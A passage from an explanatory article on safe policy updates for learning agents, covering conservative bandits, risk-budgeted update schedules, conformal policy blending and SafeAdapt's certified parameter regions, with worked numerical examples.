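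Like the stored floor under a fixed baseline, a rising floor goes out of date when requests become harder. If even the best policy can now resolve only 84% of them, no candidate is likely to reach 0.86, and the current policy stays in use even if it is also far below the floor. The owners would have to restart from a new measurement and give up the old guarantee.

### Letting past gains pay for later losses

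Some owners care more about total performance than about the level at any one moment. Researchers have studied this goal in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. One example is *Conservative Bandits* (2016) by Yifan Wu, Roshan Shariff and colleagues. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, apply the idea to policies that take many actions per run. They require that, after any number of runs k,

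V(policy in run 1) + … + V(policy in run k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V₀

With V₀ = 0.80 and α = 0.025, the agent's average up to any point must be at least 0.78. The baseline is always the original policy.

Anything above 0.78 per run adds to a surplus that the agent can use to try uncertain policies. Even the original policy adds 0.02 per run. After 1,000 runs, that surplus is 20, enough for 25 runs of a policy that always fails. If the agent instead uses a policy worth 0.90 for those 1,000 runs, the surplus is 120, enough for 428 runs of a policy worth 0.50.

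The agent does not know these values, so the algorithm uses cautious estimates. Before each run it takes three steps:

1. It selects the policy that would be best if the uncertainty in the estimates turned out in its favor.
2. It adds up lower bounds on the values of all the policies it has run so far and of the selected one.
3. If the sum meets the requirement, it runs the selected policy. Otherwise it runs the original, which rebuilds the surplus.

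The algorithm values each policy at its lower bound, so the usable surplus is smaller than the real one. If the lower bound for the policy worth 0.90 is 0.86, 1,000 runs provide a surplus of 80 instead of 120. A new policy about which nothing is known counts as 0, so the agent can run it about 100 times before using up that surplus.

To estimate a policy's value, the algorithm reweights the records of all earlier runs by comparing the policy with the mixture of policies that collected them. It caps the weights so that a few runs can't dominate, which adds some bias. Daoudi and colleagues prove that the requirement holds after every run with probability at least 1 − δ. In their bound, the extra loss from falling back on the original policy grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of runs, but halving α roughly doubles it. The proof assumes that the policies overlap enough for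 reweighting to work, which is hard to achieve when runs are long.

This rule does not protect later gains, because it lets past gains offset future losses. After 10,000 runs at 0.95, the surplus is 1,700, so the agent could spend the next 6,000 runs at 0.50 and the average since the start would still be above 0.78. Customers in that period would get much worse service than under the original policy.

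Owners could prevent this by combining the rule with a rising floor. Whenever they confirm a better policy, they would make it the new fallback, cancel the old surplus and start a new account. If the confirmed value were 0.86, the agent would have to average at least 0.975 × 0.86, or about 0.84, from then on. The losses would not compound, because each new account would start from a confirmed level at least as high as the last.

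### Planning updates in advance

The rules so far depend on testing each candidate. Zhou and colleagues consider owners who must fix an update schedule before seeing any candidates, as a manufacturer might under an FDA change control plan. A model is retrained in every period on all the data so far, and the schedule sets the periods in which the newest version replaces the one in use. The owners want the highest average value over time, but must keep the expected number of harmful updates within a budget ε. An update is harmful if the new policy has a lower value than its predecessor.

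Zhou and colleagues turn this into a problem of finding the best path. Suppose there are four periods, and the owners start with version 1 and switch to version 2 in period 2 and to version 4 in period 4. They can write this schedule as the path 1 → 2 → 4 → 5, where 5 marks the end. Each step has two numbers attached:

- **Reward:** the expected value of the version in use, multiplied by the share of periods it stays in use.
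- **Risk:** the probability that the next version is worse than this one. The last step has no risk because no update follows it.

Reward and risk both add up along the path. The owners estimate them from past or simulated training histories, and a standard algorithm finds the highest-reward path whose total risk fits the budget. The method assumes that later versions are at least as good on average as earlier ones, and that the choice of version does not affect the data for future training.

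Waiting longer makes an update safer because improvement accumulates faster than noise. If the average gain per period is μ and the noise per period is σ, then after h periods the expected gain is hμ and the noise is √h·σ. If the noise follows a bell curve, the probability that the update is harmful is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of −√h·μ/σ. For μ/σ = 0.5, this probability is 31% after one period, 16% after four and 2.3% after 16.

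Because this probability falls so quickly, a much stricter budget requires only a moderately longer wait. Suppose the owners want 20 updates with equal risk. They must wait about 27 periods before each update with a budget of 0.1, about 43 with 0.01, and about 61 with 0.001, so each tenfold reduction in the budget adds roughly 17 periods. Zhou and colleagues prove that in general the best waiting time grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of periods to the budget. This waiting time is inversely proportional to (μ/σ)², so halving the gain relative to the noise makes each wait about four times as long.

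In their simulations, a model learned from 300 observations which treatment to give, producing a new version after every five. In the setting with the least noise and a budget of 0.01, the planned schedule achieved 82% of the gain from updating every time, compared with 53% for the best fixed-interval schedule. Most of that advantage came from choosing freely when to update. A simpler method that also chose freely, but gave every update the same risk allowance, was never more than 6 percentage points behind the planned schedule.

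The results were much less encouraging on real data from the International Stroke Trial, where the policy decided which patients should get aspirin. The method scheduled no update until the budget reached 0.432, so even the safest first update had an estimated 43% chance of doing harm. Updating at all 45 opportunities would have been harmful about 22 times, no better than chance. Either the extra patients barely improved the policy, or the differences were too small to measure.

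The 82% may also be somewhat optimistic, because the schedule was chosen and scored on the same 400 simulated histories. That is also too few histories to confirm such a small risk. An update that does no harm in any of them could still have a true risk of about 0.007, so two such updates could exceed a budget of 0.01.

Zhou and colleagues' stricter version replaces each estimated risk with an upper confidence bound. This limits the chance of any harmful update to ε + δ, where δ is the chance that the bounds are wrong. With 60 versions, 400 histories and δ = 5%, however, an update that never did harm in the data would still count as about 0.11 against the risk budget. Fitting a single update into a budget of 0.01 would take about 4,500 histories.

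Each policy is compared only with the previous one, but there is no tolerance to add up. If the expected number of harmful updates really is 0.01, there is at least a 99% probability that no update lowers the value and the agent keeps both its original level and all its gains. Otherwise, nothing limits the loss, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, their budget controls how often harm occurs but not how severe it is. A schedule also does not adjust when a particular version turns out badly, so owners who can test each version before using it should still do so.

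### Blending each new policy with a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts how far the agent moves towards a new policy, whereas a test can only accept or reject it. The owners supply a safe policy, a new policy and a limit α on the average loss, where a loss might be a failed request or a broken safety rule. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the capped probabilities so that they add up to 1.

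Suppose the customer-service agent can send a standard reply, ask a question or change the customer's account, and β is 2.

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | After the cap | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reply | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Question | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Account change | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The new policy would change the account in 60% of cases, but the blended policy changes it in only 20%. The blended policy reproduces the safe policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is very large.

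The method chooses β from recorded losses. It starts with a small β, reweights the records to estimate the blended policy's average loss, and adds an allowance for the next, unseen case having the worst possible loss. It then raises β step by step and stops before the total exceeds α. It searches upward because the estimates can rise and fall as β increases. If it tried every value and took the largest that looked safe, it might pick one that looked safe only by luck.

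For losses between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · s

where s measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced by another. With α = 0.22, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the limit is about 0.26, so a success rate of at least 0.74. The guarantee is an average over the data that the owners might have collected, so an unlucky dataset can lead to a policy with a higher loss. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too slow to compute, and the practical version approximates them.

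In later rounds, the main version of the method still blends each new policy with the original safe policy. It uses the records from all earlier rounds, weighted by the mixture of policies that produced them. The limit α stays the same, so the permitted loss does not accumulate over rounds.

Prinster and colleagues also allow the previous blended policy to replace the original as the reference. In the example, a second round with β = 2 and the same new policy would then raise the share of account changes from 20% to 50%, whereas it would stay at 20% with the original as the reference. The limit on the loss is α in both cases, so this kind of chaining affects behavior more than the permitted risk. But if the data do not support any change, the agent now falls back on the previous blend, whose safety depends on earlier estimates.

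One experiment kept the original reference throughout. A model chose which examples to learn from, and at most 20% of its choices were allowed to break a constraint. On three datasets, the method kept violations at the limit over ten rounds while the model's predictions improved. In another experiment, a small language model designed sequences that imitate the structure of proteins. Without control, more than 80% of its designs soon became invalid. Moderate limits, with α above 0.6, led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

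With a fixed α, this method protects the original level but not later gains. An agent that has reached a failure rate of 10% may rise to 22%. Owners could lower α to 0.14 once they have confirmed a success rate of 0.86, but the original policy, which fails 20% of requests, would then no longer count as safe, so they would have to make the improved policy the new reference at the same time.

### Keeping every update inside a certified region

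*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) checks safety once, before any updates. Its policies are neural networks, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The method finds a range for each parameter such that a policy is safe if all its parameters are within their ranges. Training can then continue with any standard algorithm that makes small steps. After each step, the method moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

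Here, "safe" means only that a policy's most likely action is safe in every state that has at least one unsafe action. An action is unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. The owners need a rule that identifies every unsafe action, which the method uses to list these states and the safe actions in each.

The method checks a whole region at once by computing a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has three safe actions and this limit is above 75%, at least one of them must have a probability above 25%. The unsafe actions together have less than 25%, so the most likely action is safe. The check may exclude many policies that are in fact safe, especially in large networks.

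Every later update uses the same reference and the same data. The region stays centered on the original policy, and the certificate depends only on the original list of safe actions. Small changes therefore cannot add up to an unsafe policy, no matter how many updates there are.

Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one task and then retrained them on a second. In Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, only 10% of runs on the first task were safe after ordinary retraining. The figure was 60% with a method that discourages changes to important parameters and 100% with SafeAdapt. All three methods learned the second task perfectly. On larger grids, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the first task but did slightly worse on the second.

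The other test shows that the certificate covers little beyond the listed actions. In Poisoned Apple, an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After retraining with SafeAdapt, it still chose a safe action in every listed state of the first task, but its reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after ordinary retraining. Similarly, a customer-service agent with this protection might never delete an account but resolve far fewer requests than before.

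Anisimov and colleagues tested only one change of task and leave longer sequences to future work. The certificate also assumes a finite number of states, a complete list of unsafe actions and an agent that always takes its most likely action. If a later task brought new unsafe actions, owners could certify a second region around the improved policy and keep all further updates inside both. Each added region can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so this approach, like a rising floor, may eventually leave little room for improvement.
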